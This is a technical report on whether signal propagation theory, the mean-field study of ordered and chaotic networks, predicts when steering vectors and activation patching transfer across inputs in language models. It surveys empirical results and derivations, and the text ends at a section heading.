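# Does signal propagation theory predict when activation interventions transfer across inputs?

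## What are activation interventions, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An activation intervention is a change that a researcher makes to a neural network's activations, the intermediate results it computes while processing an input. The weights and the prompt stay the same. Two kinds are common in work on language models. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations to push the output toward some behaviour, such as refusing requests or agreeing with the user. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on another input, usually to find out which part of the network carries a certain piece of information.

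Either can work well on the inputs it was developed on but have little effect, or the opposite effect, on others. An intervention transfers when it has the same effect on new inputs, in sign and roughly in size. Signal propagation theory is a body of mathematics about how small differences grow or shrink as they pass through a deep network. It is a natural place to look for an explanation of transfer, since an intervention is a difference that passes through the remaining layers. Whether the theory predicts transfer depends a good deal on the kind of transfer.

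### The transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A transformer then turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model used in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

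A layer has two working parts. Attention brings information from earlier token positions into the current one, with weights that themselves depend on the activations. The feed-forward block transforms the activation at each position on its own. Neither part replaces the activation it receives. Each computes an output and adds it, so that a running sum, the residual stream, builds up at every position. Before an activation enters either part, a normalization step rescales it to a standard size. With h for the activation and F for attention or the feed-forward block, one step is

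h_new = h + F(norm(h))

After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Another function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To write a longer text, the model appends the chosen token to the input and runs again.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains what happens when someone adds a vector v to the residual stream at one layer. The stream is a sum, so v stays in it, but every later layer now receives a different input and therefore adds a different output. The change in each layer's output depends on the normalization, the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block and what attention brings in from other positions, all of which vary with the prompt.

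### Building a steering vector, and patching

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When prompted with "I hate you because", the unaltered model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the difference vector added to its activations, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

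A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore average over hundreds of pairs, and most later studies follow them. One of the questions that Braun (2025) uses in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Option A is to wait and option B is to take the 10 dollars. To get a vector for short-sightedness, Braun runs the model on the question twice, once with "B" already filled in as the answer and once with "A", records the activation at the answer letter in layer 13, and subtracts. The two runs share everything except the letter. Averaging over 250 such questions should then cancel whatever is peculiar to one question:

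v = average over questions of [h(question, matching answer) − h(question, opposite answer)]

The vector v equals the mean activation for matching answers minus the mean for opposite answers, hence the name "difference of means". To steer the model, one adds a·v at the same layer while it answers new questions, where a is a chosen strength.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the activation at one chosen place with the saved one. The experimenter then compares the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", and repeats the process for other places in the network. If the output moves from Rome toward Paris, the overwritten activation carried information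 that distinguishes the two landmarks. The experiment cannot detect components that process only what the prompts have in common, such as those that represent that the sentence is about a location.

The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one (denoising) tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction (noising) tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations being replaced. If the right answer requires two components at once, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, so denoising them one at a time would make both look unimportant.

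A patch is also an addition, since replacing h with h′ is the same as adding h′ − h. Steering adds the same vector for every input, whereas the vector a patch adds depends on the pair of prompts. When a patching result transfers to other prompts, the same location in the network plays the same role for those prompts.

### The effect on a single input

To say how much an intervention did, one needs a behavioural score m. For the question about dollars, Braun takes the logit of "B" minus the logit of "A". The effect on an input x is the change in that score:

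effect(x) = m(x, with a·v added) − m(x)

If the effect is negative although the vector should have raised the score, x is an anti-steerable input.

For a very small change, calculus gives the effect directly. Let g(x) be the gradient of the score with respect to the activation at the place of the intervention. Each entry of this sensitivity vector is the rate at which the score rises when the corresponding entry of the activation rises. Then

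effect(x) ≈ a · v·g(x) = a · |v| · |g(x)| · cos θ(x)

where θ(x) is the angle between the steering vector and the sensitivity vector. If the vector goes in at several token positions, their contributions add, and g(x) is the sum of the gradients at those positions.

The formula was used earlier for patching, with h′ − h in place of a·v. Nanda proposed it in *Attribution Patching* as a shortcut, because one backward pass through the network gives an estimate for every activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same first-order expansion to the connections between components. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, states it for steering with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. The formula is an approximation,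 and Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that its leading error comes from the curvature of the score along the edit, which can change the size or even the sign of the estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) is motivated by the same problem.

In the formula, a and |v| are the same for every input. The length |g(x)| measures how strongly the score on this input can react to a small change of a given size, and the cosine measures how far v points in the direction that raises it. With a positive strength, only the cosine can be negative, so the cosine alone sets the sign. An example with activations of just two numbers makes the point. Take v = (1, 0), a = 1 and two inputs:

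| Input | Sensitivity vector | Its length | Cosine with v | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (2, 1) | 2.24 | +0.89 | +2 |
| x2 | (−2, 1) | 2.24 | −0.89 | −2 |

The two inputs are equally sensitive, but the same vector moves them in opposite directions. Increasing the strength to a = 2 only makes the effects larger, at +4 and −4. If four in five inputs are like x1 and the fifth is like x2, the mean effect at a = 1 is +1.2, so anyone who looks only at the mean will miss the problem and think the vector works.

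Signal propagation theory deals with perturbations, meaning any difference between the altered activation and the original one. It does not in itself cover behavioural scores. It centres on the Jacobian J(x), the matrix that converts a very small change at one layer into the resulting change at a later layer for a given input. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) computes Jacobians for the separate parts of a trained transformer and describes the path through many layers as the product of the layers' Jacobians. The entries of J(x) depend on the input because attention weights, feed-forward activity and the size of the activation before normalization all do. A small perturbation a·v becomes a·J(x)v at the later layer. Its gain, the factor by which its length changes, is |J(x)v| / |v|.

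If w is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation at that later layer, then the sensitivity vector g(x) is the transpose of the Jacobian J(x) times w, and the first-order effect is a · w·J(x)v. The gain determines the length of J(x)v, but not whether it points along w or against it. To extend the example, let w = (1, 0), let J(x1) have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and let J(x2) have the rows (−2, 1) and (0, 1). These matrices produce the sensitivity vectors in the table, and the gain of v is 2 on both inputs.

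The two matrices also have the same singular values, about 2.29 and 0.87, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions. Any statistic built from singular values is therefore the same for x1 and x2. That includes the two that Jaca and colleagues report for the feed-forward block, the largest possible stretch and the average expansion of a randomly oriented perturbation. This is a constructed example, and in a trained model larger responses might tend to point in a favourable direction, but the algebra does not require it and someone would have to measure it.

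### What counts as transfer

The minimum requirement for transfer is that the effect keeps the same sign on new inputs. Braun measures violations as the share of held-out test questions on which steering lowers the score it should raise. This requirement probably matters most in practice, because users can tolerate a vector that works unevenly more easily than one that has the opposite effect.

Some measures of consistency ignore sign. Duan computes the cosine between the change in all the logits in one context and the mean change over contexts, then averages either the cosines or their absolute values. Suppose a vector shifts the logits one way in three contexts and by the same amount in the opposite direction in a fourth. The signed average is 0.5, but the unsigned average is 1. Duan's test on fresh contexts relies mainly on the unsigned average, so a vector can do well on it even if its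 effect reverses in a fair number of contexts.

A stricter requirement is that the effect have a similar size across inputs. Effects of +2 and +0.1 have the same sign, but the smaller one will rarely change an answer. Even when the effect is +2 on every input, it flips the answer if the score started at −0.5 but not if it started at −3. A vector can therefore transfer perfectly as measured by the score but change the answer on only some inputs, so it helps to look at the score first.

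The most demanding kind of transfer requires an intervention to produce the same behaviour in generated text. A logit difference covers only the next token, but a reply may contain hundreds of tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free-form replies and concluded that steering worked in both directions for all seven behaviours they tried, but their ratings don't show this for every behaviour. In Llama 2 7B Chat, subtracting the vector for coordination with other AIs raised the rating from 0.26 to 0.58 instead of lowering it, and the refusal vector barely changed the refusal rating.

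*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also finds that steering that succeeds on multiple-choice questions carries over to free text for only some behaviours. An effect on the model's choice of answer letter is therefore weak evidence about what it will write. Ratings for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 1.35 under negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the rating from 1.86 to about 2.08.

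In this report, transfer means transfer across inputs, with the vector, layer and model held fixed. Researchers also use the word for other things. Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from layer 13 and added them at other layers. The effect persisted, was larger at some earlier layers, and dropped steeply around layer 17. They also moved vectors from the base version of Llama 2 to the chat version, which worked fairly well. Duan finds that a procedure for picking well-behaved features transfers between models more reliably than any particular predictor does. Transfer can also occur between concepts. Braun cites earlier work in which steering toward positive sentiment also made models refuse fewer harmful requests. These results are mostly averages over many inputs, so a vector that still works at another layer or in another model may backfire on the same minority of prompts.

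To predict transfer across inputs, signal propagation theory would have to provide a quantity that varies between inputs and tracks the intervention's effect. A number that describes the whole network or one layer might explain why steering works better at layer 13 than at layer 25, but it cannot explain why steering works on one question and backfires on the next, since the number is the same for both. A gain computed separately for each input does vary, and might help predict the size of the effect, but it has no sign and so cannot predict the effect's direction. The sensitivity vector meets both conditions as long as the perturbation is small, but it can be computed as an ordinary gradient, without signal propagation theory. The theory would add something if it could predict more about the alignment between v and g(x) than the gradient alone does, or identify the inputs on which the gradient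 stops being reliable.

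## How much does the effect of a steering vector vary from input to input?

Early papers on steering vectors mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* and found that many vectors with a positive average effect have the opposite effect on a large share of inputs.

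They used 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Most come from Model-Written Evaluations, a collection that a language model generated to test for traits such as wealth-seeking, political views or willingness to accept new goals. For each dataset, they built a difference-of-means vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%, in both Llama 2 7B Chat and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the logit difference at each, and fitted a straight line. The slope is their measure of steerability. If the response is linear over that range, the slope equals v·g(x), the first-order effect at a strength of 1.

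Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and was always negative for some inputs. The values usually formed one cluster around the median in datasets where it was high, but often formed two where it was low, sometimes with one below zero. On several datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Braun later tested 36 datasets from the same collection on Llama 2 7B Chat, at a single strength of 1. Steering lowered the score on about a third of all questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. A badly chosen layer doesn't seem to be the cause, since Tan and colleagues repeated their layer search on the worst datasets and nearly always arrived at the same layer.

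Datasets that are easy to steer in one model tend to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But the correlation compares dataset averages, so it doesn't show whether steering fails on the same questions in both models. The correlation is lower (0.465) for how much steerability varies within a dataset.

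### Preference for an answer letter

Some of the variation comes simply from which option is the matching answer. Tan and colleagues split the questions by whether the matching answer was "A" or "B" and, where the options were "Yes" and "No", by whether it was "Yes" or "No". Many vectors worked much better for one group than for the other.

Such a preference could produce two clusters. Suppose a vector raises the score by c because of the trait, and also raises the logit of "A" relative to "B" by b, regardless of what the options contain. The effect is then c + b when "A" is the matching answer and c − b when "B" is. With c = 0.5 and b = 1, the half of the questions where "A" matches move by +1.5 and the other half by −0.5, so the mean effect is +0.5.

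Tan and colleagues found a preference for one answer letter even after they balanced the letters in the training data. Balancing should cancel a fixed preference, since the preference is added in half of the differences and subtracted in the other half. The preferred letter also varied by dataset. The vector for accepting neutral changes to one's goals worked better when steering toward "B", and the one for self-awareness as a language model worked better toward "A". Perhaps the letter's contribution to the activations depends on what the options say, or perhaps the later layers turn the same vector into a stronger push toward one letter. The second explanation involves propagation, so the letter preference doesn't by itself rule out a role for the theory. On some datasets the letter and the Yes/No wording account for much of the variance in the steering effect between inputs, but on others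 most of it remains unexplained.

### What the training activations predict

Braun asks why some behaviours are easier to steer than others, and looks for the answer in the activations that go into the vector. Let Δ be the difference in activations for one training question, so that v is the average of Δ over the training questions. The first predictor, directional agreement, is the average cosine between Δ and v. The second is how well the two groups of activations separate when projected onto the line through their means:

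d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((var₊ + var₋)/2)

Across the 36 datasets, both predictors correlate significantly with the average effect, and datasets with higher values also have fewer anti-steerable questions. The two groups barely overlap along the line on the most steerable datasets but overlap heavily on the least steerable ones.

The average cosine between the individual differences Δ and the steering vector v can be estimated from their lengths. The length of v is the average of |Δ| times the cosine, so if all the differences have about the same length, the ratio of that length to |v| is roughly one over the average cosine. Braun finds ratios near 2 on the most steerable datasets, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees. On the least steerable datasets the ratios are above 4, which implies an average cosine below 0.25, or an angle of more than 75 degrees.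 Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so the differences do share a common direction, but even a good steering vector fits any one question only roughly. More data wouldn't help much, because for most datasets a vector computed from 150 questions already has a cosine above 0.95 with one computed from 500.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) finds much the same in newer models. It tests six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. It measures separation by a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two groups. Across combinations of dataset and layer, this ratio correlates with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Directional agreement correlates nearly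 as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82. The correlation with the signal-to-noise ratio is still 0.74 after controlling for either dataset or layer, so a few easy datasets or good layers are unlikely to explain the whole result.

These predictors don't predict the effect on a particular input, because each is one number for a dataset, or for a dataset at one layer. At best, they predict how many questions will fail. One could compute the cosine between v and a test question's own Δ, but the published correlations don't show whether that cosine tracks the effect on that question. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) relates steering effects to "linear accessibility", a measure of how well a concept lines up with the model's output space. Its high rank correlations (0.86 to 0.91 in five models) are also across concepts rather than individual inputs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026)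 makes predictions for individual prompts, with a classifier that uses the first few steered tokens.

### Is a single direction too simple?

Braun attributes the failures to using a single vector, which can't fit every question if moving from the opposite behaviour to the matching one takes a different shift on different questions. On this view the problem is mainly variation in direction, since the lengths of the differences vary by a similar relative amount on steerable and unsteerable datasets. Bhattarai and Alhanai's experiment with artificial activations fits this account. They knew the true direction in advance, and the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched it.

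The account is plausible, but I would not treat it as settled by these correlations.

Braun notes that the geometry and the steering effect could share a common cause. Agreement and separation also describe only where activations lie at the layer of the intervention, whereas the effect, v·g(x), depends on how every later layer responds. Two questions could therefore have identical differences but different sensitivity vectors. The experiment with artificial activations can't link the geometry to the effect, because it has no later layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* describes concepts in a real model that are present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering toward them has no effect.

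One of Braun's checks is also only weak evidence that a better steering direction than the mean difference exists. In this check, two standard classifiers, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression, separate the two groups of activations even on datasets that steer badly. But the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on, and each activation has 4,096 dimensions. With fewer points than dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

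### The same questions with a different vector

A more informative comparison keeps the test questions fixed and changes the vector. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, an earlier workshop paper from the same project, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of training prompt. The prompts contained the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or a combination of these. The resulting vectors for one behaviour had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet all seven types raised the average score, none was clearly best, and each left 29% to 43% of questions anti-steerable.

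The thesis also compares the effects of vectors from different prompt types on individual questions. Across datasets, the effects for many pairs of prompt types correlate above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations are much more mixed, and the effects of the vector from five worked examples correlate negatively with those of several others. So a question that resists one vector may respond well to another vector for the same behaviour. Whether a question is anti-steerable depends on the vector as well as the question, as the formula v·g(x) implies. A measure of how strongly an input amplifies perturbations in general could not account for this, because it does not depend on the vector.

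Other evidence suggests that the choice of training activations matters more than these averages imply. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the intervention procedure fixed in three models and varied only the text and token positions that supplied the activations. They counted a reply as a success if another model judged that it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The success rate averaged 0.476 for vectors taken from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, but only 0.198 for vectors averaged over answers that displayed it. These results may differ from Braun's because Braun scored a choice between two letters, while Ye and colleagues scored free text on targets such as mentioning coffee or using many emoji. A weak effect can come from a poor vector as well as from the way the network passes it on.

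### Changing the wording of the prompt

Tan and colleagues also tested their vectors after adding an instruction to the prompt, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Steering generally still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well without the instruction. The rank correlation between the two conditions was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average with the instruction, especially in Qwen.

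Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran a much larger test of this kind with function vectors. A function vector makes a model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without examples in the prompt. It is the mean activation on prompts with worked examples minus the mean on prompts without them. The study covers 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task has eight templates, such as "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =", which gives 4,032 ordered pairs of a source and a target template. In the base version of Llama, accuracy was usually about as high on other templates as on the vector's own:

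| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| Plural | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |
| Antonym | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Capital of a country | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| Capitalize a word | 0.413 | 0.348 |
| Synonym | 0.357 | 0.316 |
| Colour of an object | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| First letter | 0.357 | 0.340 |

Steering was most reliable for plurals in the two Gemma models, where accuracy on other templates was at least 0.994. Accuracy varied much more between models than between templates. For naming a word's category, same-template accuracy was 0.085 in base Llama and 0.902 in base Gemma. For capitalization, accuracy ranged from 0.413 to 0.865 in the Llama and Gemma models but was below 0.09 in Mistral.

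When transfer failed, the vector had usually worked poorly on its own template too (correlation 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model). The cosine between the vectors from two templates barely helped predict transfer. The task alone explained 40% to 58% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and adding the cosine explained at most 1.1 percentage points more.

These results are encouraging for steering, but Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and strength, which probably overstates how well the vectors work. Accuracy is also averaged over words. Steering almost never reduced this average below the unsteered level, but it could still have pushed individual words the wrong way, as the paper acknowledges.

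Nadaf then used patching to find where transfer between templates happens. The experiment swaps residual-stream activations, one layer at a time, between a run with a function vector from the wrong template and a run with one from the right template, and measures how much accuracy returns. For past tense, plural, antonym and first letter, accuracy recovered fully at certain layers in four or five of the six models. For reversing a word and flipping the sentiment of a sentence, no accuracy returned at any layer in five of the six. These zeros are weak evidence about location, because the vectors barely worked on those tasks and so left hardly any accuracy to restore. Average recovery over all cases and layers was only 0.10 to 0.30.

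*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors, which replace an activation instead of adding to it, in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Performance varied greatly, and many models showed no improvement. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The most likely explanation is that whether function vectors work depends on whether the model can do the task at all, which varies more between models than the ability to choose between two stated options.

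### Where the model starts

Nadaf's data support that explanation. A model's accuracy without steering or examples correlates at 0.72 to 0.87 with its accuracy under steering, so function vectors seem to bring out abilities the model already has. The evidence is weaker for trait vectors. Tan and colleagues found that a vector transfers better between two prompt settings if the unsteered model behaves similarly in both, but the rank correlations between the difference in behaviour and transfer success were only −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen.

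The starting point also matters for a purely mathematical reason. The softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. With two possible answers, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is its logit minus the other's. Suppose steering raises d by exactly 1 on every input:

| Probability before | d before | d after | Probability after | Change |
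|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | +0.231 |
| 0.990 | 4.60 | 5.60 | 0.996 | +0.006 |
| 0.010 | −4.60 | −3.60 | 0.027 | +0.017 |

The change in probability is about 37 times as large in the first row as in the second, although the vector had the same effect on the logits. Anyone who measures steering by probabilities, or by how often the answer changes, will therefore see large differences between inputs even if the perturbation propagates identically on all of them. But the softmax can't explain the anti-steerable questions, because with two answers p always rises when d rises, and because both Tan and Braun measured the logit difference directly.

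In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They added one of the vectors to Qwen2.5-Math-7B after its last layer, which left almost nothing for it to propagate through. Its effect on token probabilities still varied greatly by position and was concentrated on the first generated token, where it promoted the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt produced about 75% of the vector's gain in accuracy.

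The trained vectors are also among the more dependable examples of steering. At many layers, a single vector recovered a substantial part of the improvement from training the whole model. For vectors at earlier layers, Sinii and colleagues measured whether the change they caused pointed the same way on different tokens as it moved through the network. In the Qwen model, the average cosine between a token's change and the mean change was at least 0.8 one layer later. It then declined but stayed above 0.3, and rose again in the later layers. At least for these vectors, later layers distort the change differently on different tokens but don't erase its common direction. The experiment didn't include vectors that often backfire, so it doesn't show whether they fail because they lose their common direction.

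## What does the theory of ordered and chaotic networks say?

Signal propagation theory took its present form in 2016 and 2017. It describes networks with random weights, as they are before training, and was developed to explain why training works in some very deep networks and stalls in others. A random network has no behaviour to steer, but small differences pass through its layers as they do in a trained model, and the random weights make it possible to calculate how fast those differences grow.

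Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, did this for fully connected networks, which have neither attention nor a residual stream. Each layer computes

h_l = W_l φ(h_{l−1}) + b_l

where h_l is the activation at layer l, W_l a matrix of weights, b_l a vector of constants called biases, and φ a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Two common choices for φ are tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a layer has N entries (its width), each weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, and each bias is a draw with variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps the entries at about the same size however wide the layer is.

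### The length of a signal

Let q_l be the mean of the squared entries of h_l, or equivalently its squared length divided by N. Each entry of h_l is a sum of N independent random terms plus a bias, so in a wide layer it is close to normally distributed. Its variance is the sum of the variances of the terms. The weight on entry j of the previous layer contributes (σ_w²/N)·φ(h_j)², and adding up all N contributions gives σ_w² times the mean of φ(h_j)². The entries h_j are themselves roughly normal with variance q_{l−1}, and there are so many of them that their mean is practically equal to the expected value. Therefore

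q_l = σ_w² · E[φ(√q_{l−1} · z)²] + σ_b²

where z is a standard normal variable and E is the average over z. Replacing an average over many neurons by an expected value is the step that makes this a mean-field theory.

ReLU sets half of the entries to zero and leaves the other half unchanged, so q_l = (σ_w²/2)·q_{l−1} + σ_b². With σ_w² = 2 and no biases, the length never changes. For tanh without biases, every input shrinks to zero if σ_w is below 1. If σ_w is above 1, short inputs grow and long ones shrink until they all reach the same length. With biases there is also a single stable length, q*. In Poole and colleagues' simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, the length often settled within four layers, whatever its starting value.

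### The correlation between two inputs

Now run two inputs a and b through the same network, and let c_l be the correlation between their activations at layer l. Once both have reached the length q*, the same reasoning as before gives

c_l = (σ_w² · E[φ(u_a) φ(u_b)] + σ_b²) / q*

where u_a and u_b are normal variables with variance q* and correlation c_{l−1}. Identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 is always a fixed point of this recursion. Inputs that are nearly identical may become more alike or less alike, depending on the slope of the recursion at c = 1. That slope is

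χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* · z)²]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The squared distance between the two activations is 2Nq*(1 − c), so when the inputs are close together, each layer multiplies their squared distance by χ.

The Jacobian leads to the same quantity, χ. The nonlinearity first multiplies each entry u_j of a small perturbation u by φ′(h_j). This multiplies the squared length of u by the average of φ′², as long as the large entries of u don't fall mostly on neurons with particularly steep or flat slopes. The weight matrix then multiplies the expected squared length by σ_w², so the two steps together multiply it by χ.

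Since χ applies to the squared length, the gain over L layers is χ^(L/2). Small departures from 1 add up quickly:

| χ | Gain over 10 layers | Gain over 50 layers | Gain over 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| 1.1 | 1.61 | 10.8 | 117 |

### Two phases and the boundary between them

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where small differences shrink and, after enough layers, all inputs have almost the same activation. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where small differences grow. At χ = 1, it is at the edge of chaos. The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithmic growth rate of a small perturbation per layer. It equals half the logarithm of χ, so it is negative in the ordered phase and positive in the chaotic phase.

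Increasing the weight variance with the biases held fixed moves a tanh network from the ordered phase to the chaotic phase. With small weights, the biases dominate and make all activations alike, because they are the same for every input. With larger weights, the activations for two inputs settle at a correlation c* between 0 and 1, and c* approaches 0 as the weights become very large. In the chaotic phase, the distance between two activations therefore grows exponentially only at first. Once their correlation reaches c*, their squared distance levels off at 2Nq*(1 − c*), and χ no longer describes how it changes.

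*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) shows that the gap between c_l and its final value c* shrinks roughly as e^(−l/ξ). The depth scale ξ sets roughly how many layers information about the difference between two inputs can travel through. In the ordered phase ξ = −1/log χ, which is 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9, about 100 for χ = 0.99 and about 1,000 for χ = 0.999. At the edge of chaos ξ is infinite, but the corresponding scale for the length of a single signal stays short. Dropout, a training method that switches off neurons at random, removes the edge of chaos because two copies of the same input no longer stay identical when different neurons are off.

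Going back one layer also multiplies the mean squared gradient by χ, so gradients vanish exponentially in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. A sensitivity vector is a gradient, so in a random network χ also determines its length at each layer. Schoenholz and colleagues checked the gradient prediction on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, and it held over many orders of magnitude.

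### Dynamical isometry

Because χ is an average over directions, a network at the edge of chaos can still stretch some perturbations a great deal and erase others. For example, a Jacobian whose singular values are all 1 has a mean squared singular value of 1, and so does a Jacobian with 1% of its singular values equal to 10 and the rest equal to 0 (0.01 × 10² = 1).

Suppose activations have 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 2 7B Chat. The uneven Jacobian then stretches 41 directions tenfold and erases the other 4,055. A random vector has a small component along each of the 41, so its gain is usually between 0.9 and 1.1, and it would be hard to distinguish the two Jacobians using random perturbations. But a chosen vector, such as a steering vector, can have any gain between 0 and 10 under the uneven Jacobian, so the average gain may be a poor estimate of a steering vector's gain.

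Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all singular values are close to 1, so that every perturbation keeps its length and any two perturbations keep the angle between them. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated which networks can satisfy it. They compared Gaussian weights, meaning independent normal draws as above, with orthogonal weights, which are random rotations multiplied by a constant. They also used hard tanh, a simplified tanh that leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and is flat outside that range. Let p be the share of hard-tanh neurons in the unchanged range. In wide networks at the edge of chaos, the variance of the squared singular values after L layers is as follows:

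| Function φ | Weights | Variance for large L | Can reach isometry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear network) | Orthogonal | 0 | Yes |
| None (linear network) | Gaussian | L | No |
| ReLU | Orthogonal | L | No |
| ReLU | Gaussian | 2L | No |
| Hard tanh | Orthogonal | L(1 − p)/p | Yes, if p is close to 1 |
| Hard tanh | Gaussian | L/p | No |

In a linear network with Gaussian weights and 50 layers, the largest singular value is about 12, while most of the others are close to 0. Orthogonal weights don't prevent this spread in ReLU networks, because every layer sets about half of the entries to zero and has to enlarge the rest to keep the average at 1. Hard tanh networks with orthogonal weights can avoid it if the signals are small enough to stay in the linear part of the function. Over L layers, a fraction of about 1 − 1/L of the neurons has to behave linearly, which is 98% for 50 layers.

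Even perfect isometry does not guarantee that an intervention transfers, because it constrains each input's Jacobian separately. The Jacobian for one input could leave every vector unchanged while the Jacobian for another reverses v. Both Jacobians can preserve all lengths and angles, but v would have opposite effects on the two inputs.

### Skip connections

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, extended the theory to fully connected networks with a residual stream. Their simplest version is

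x_l = x_{l−1} + φ(W_l x_{l−1} + b_l)

With skip connections, each layer also passes on an unchanged copy of the activation it receives. Going back one layer then multiplies the mean squared gradient by 1 + σ_w² · E[φ′²], where the 1 comes from that copy. This factor can't fall below 1, so gradients can't vanish.

In a deep tanh network with skip connections, perturbations grow more slowly than exponentially because the activation itself grows. Every layer adds a roughly constant amount to the activation's squared length, so after l layers a typical input to tanh has a size proportional to √l. Tanh is steep only near zero, so the share of neurons with an appreciable slope falls as 1/√l, and layer l multiplies the squared perturbation by about 1 + k/√l for some constant k. The product of these factors over L layers, which is the total gain, grows roughly as e^(2k√L). Squaring the gain therefore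 takes about four times the depth, compared with twice the depth in an ordinary chaotic network.

The correlation between two inputs also approaches its final value much more slowly. In the simplest tanh version, the remaining gap shrinks with depth l roughly as l^(−0.36), rather than exponentially. Yang and Schoenholz describe such networks as hovering near the edge of chaos for many layers.

ReLU is an exception. In the version with a second weight matrix after φ, the squared perturbation grows exponentially, by a factor of 1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2 per layer, where σ_v² is the variance setting for the second matrix. With σ_w² = 1.69 and σ_v² = 1.5, this factor is about 2.3, and the values overflowed in simulations after around 100 layers. But the squared length of the activation grows at essentially the same rate, so a very small perturbation stays about the same size relative to the activation.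 A large gain in a residual network may therefore reflect growth of the whole stream rather than special sensitivity to the perturbation.

### What the experiments tested

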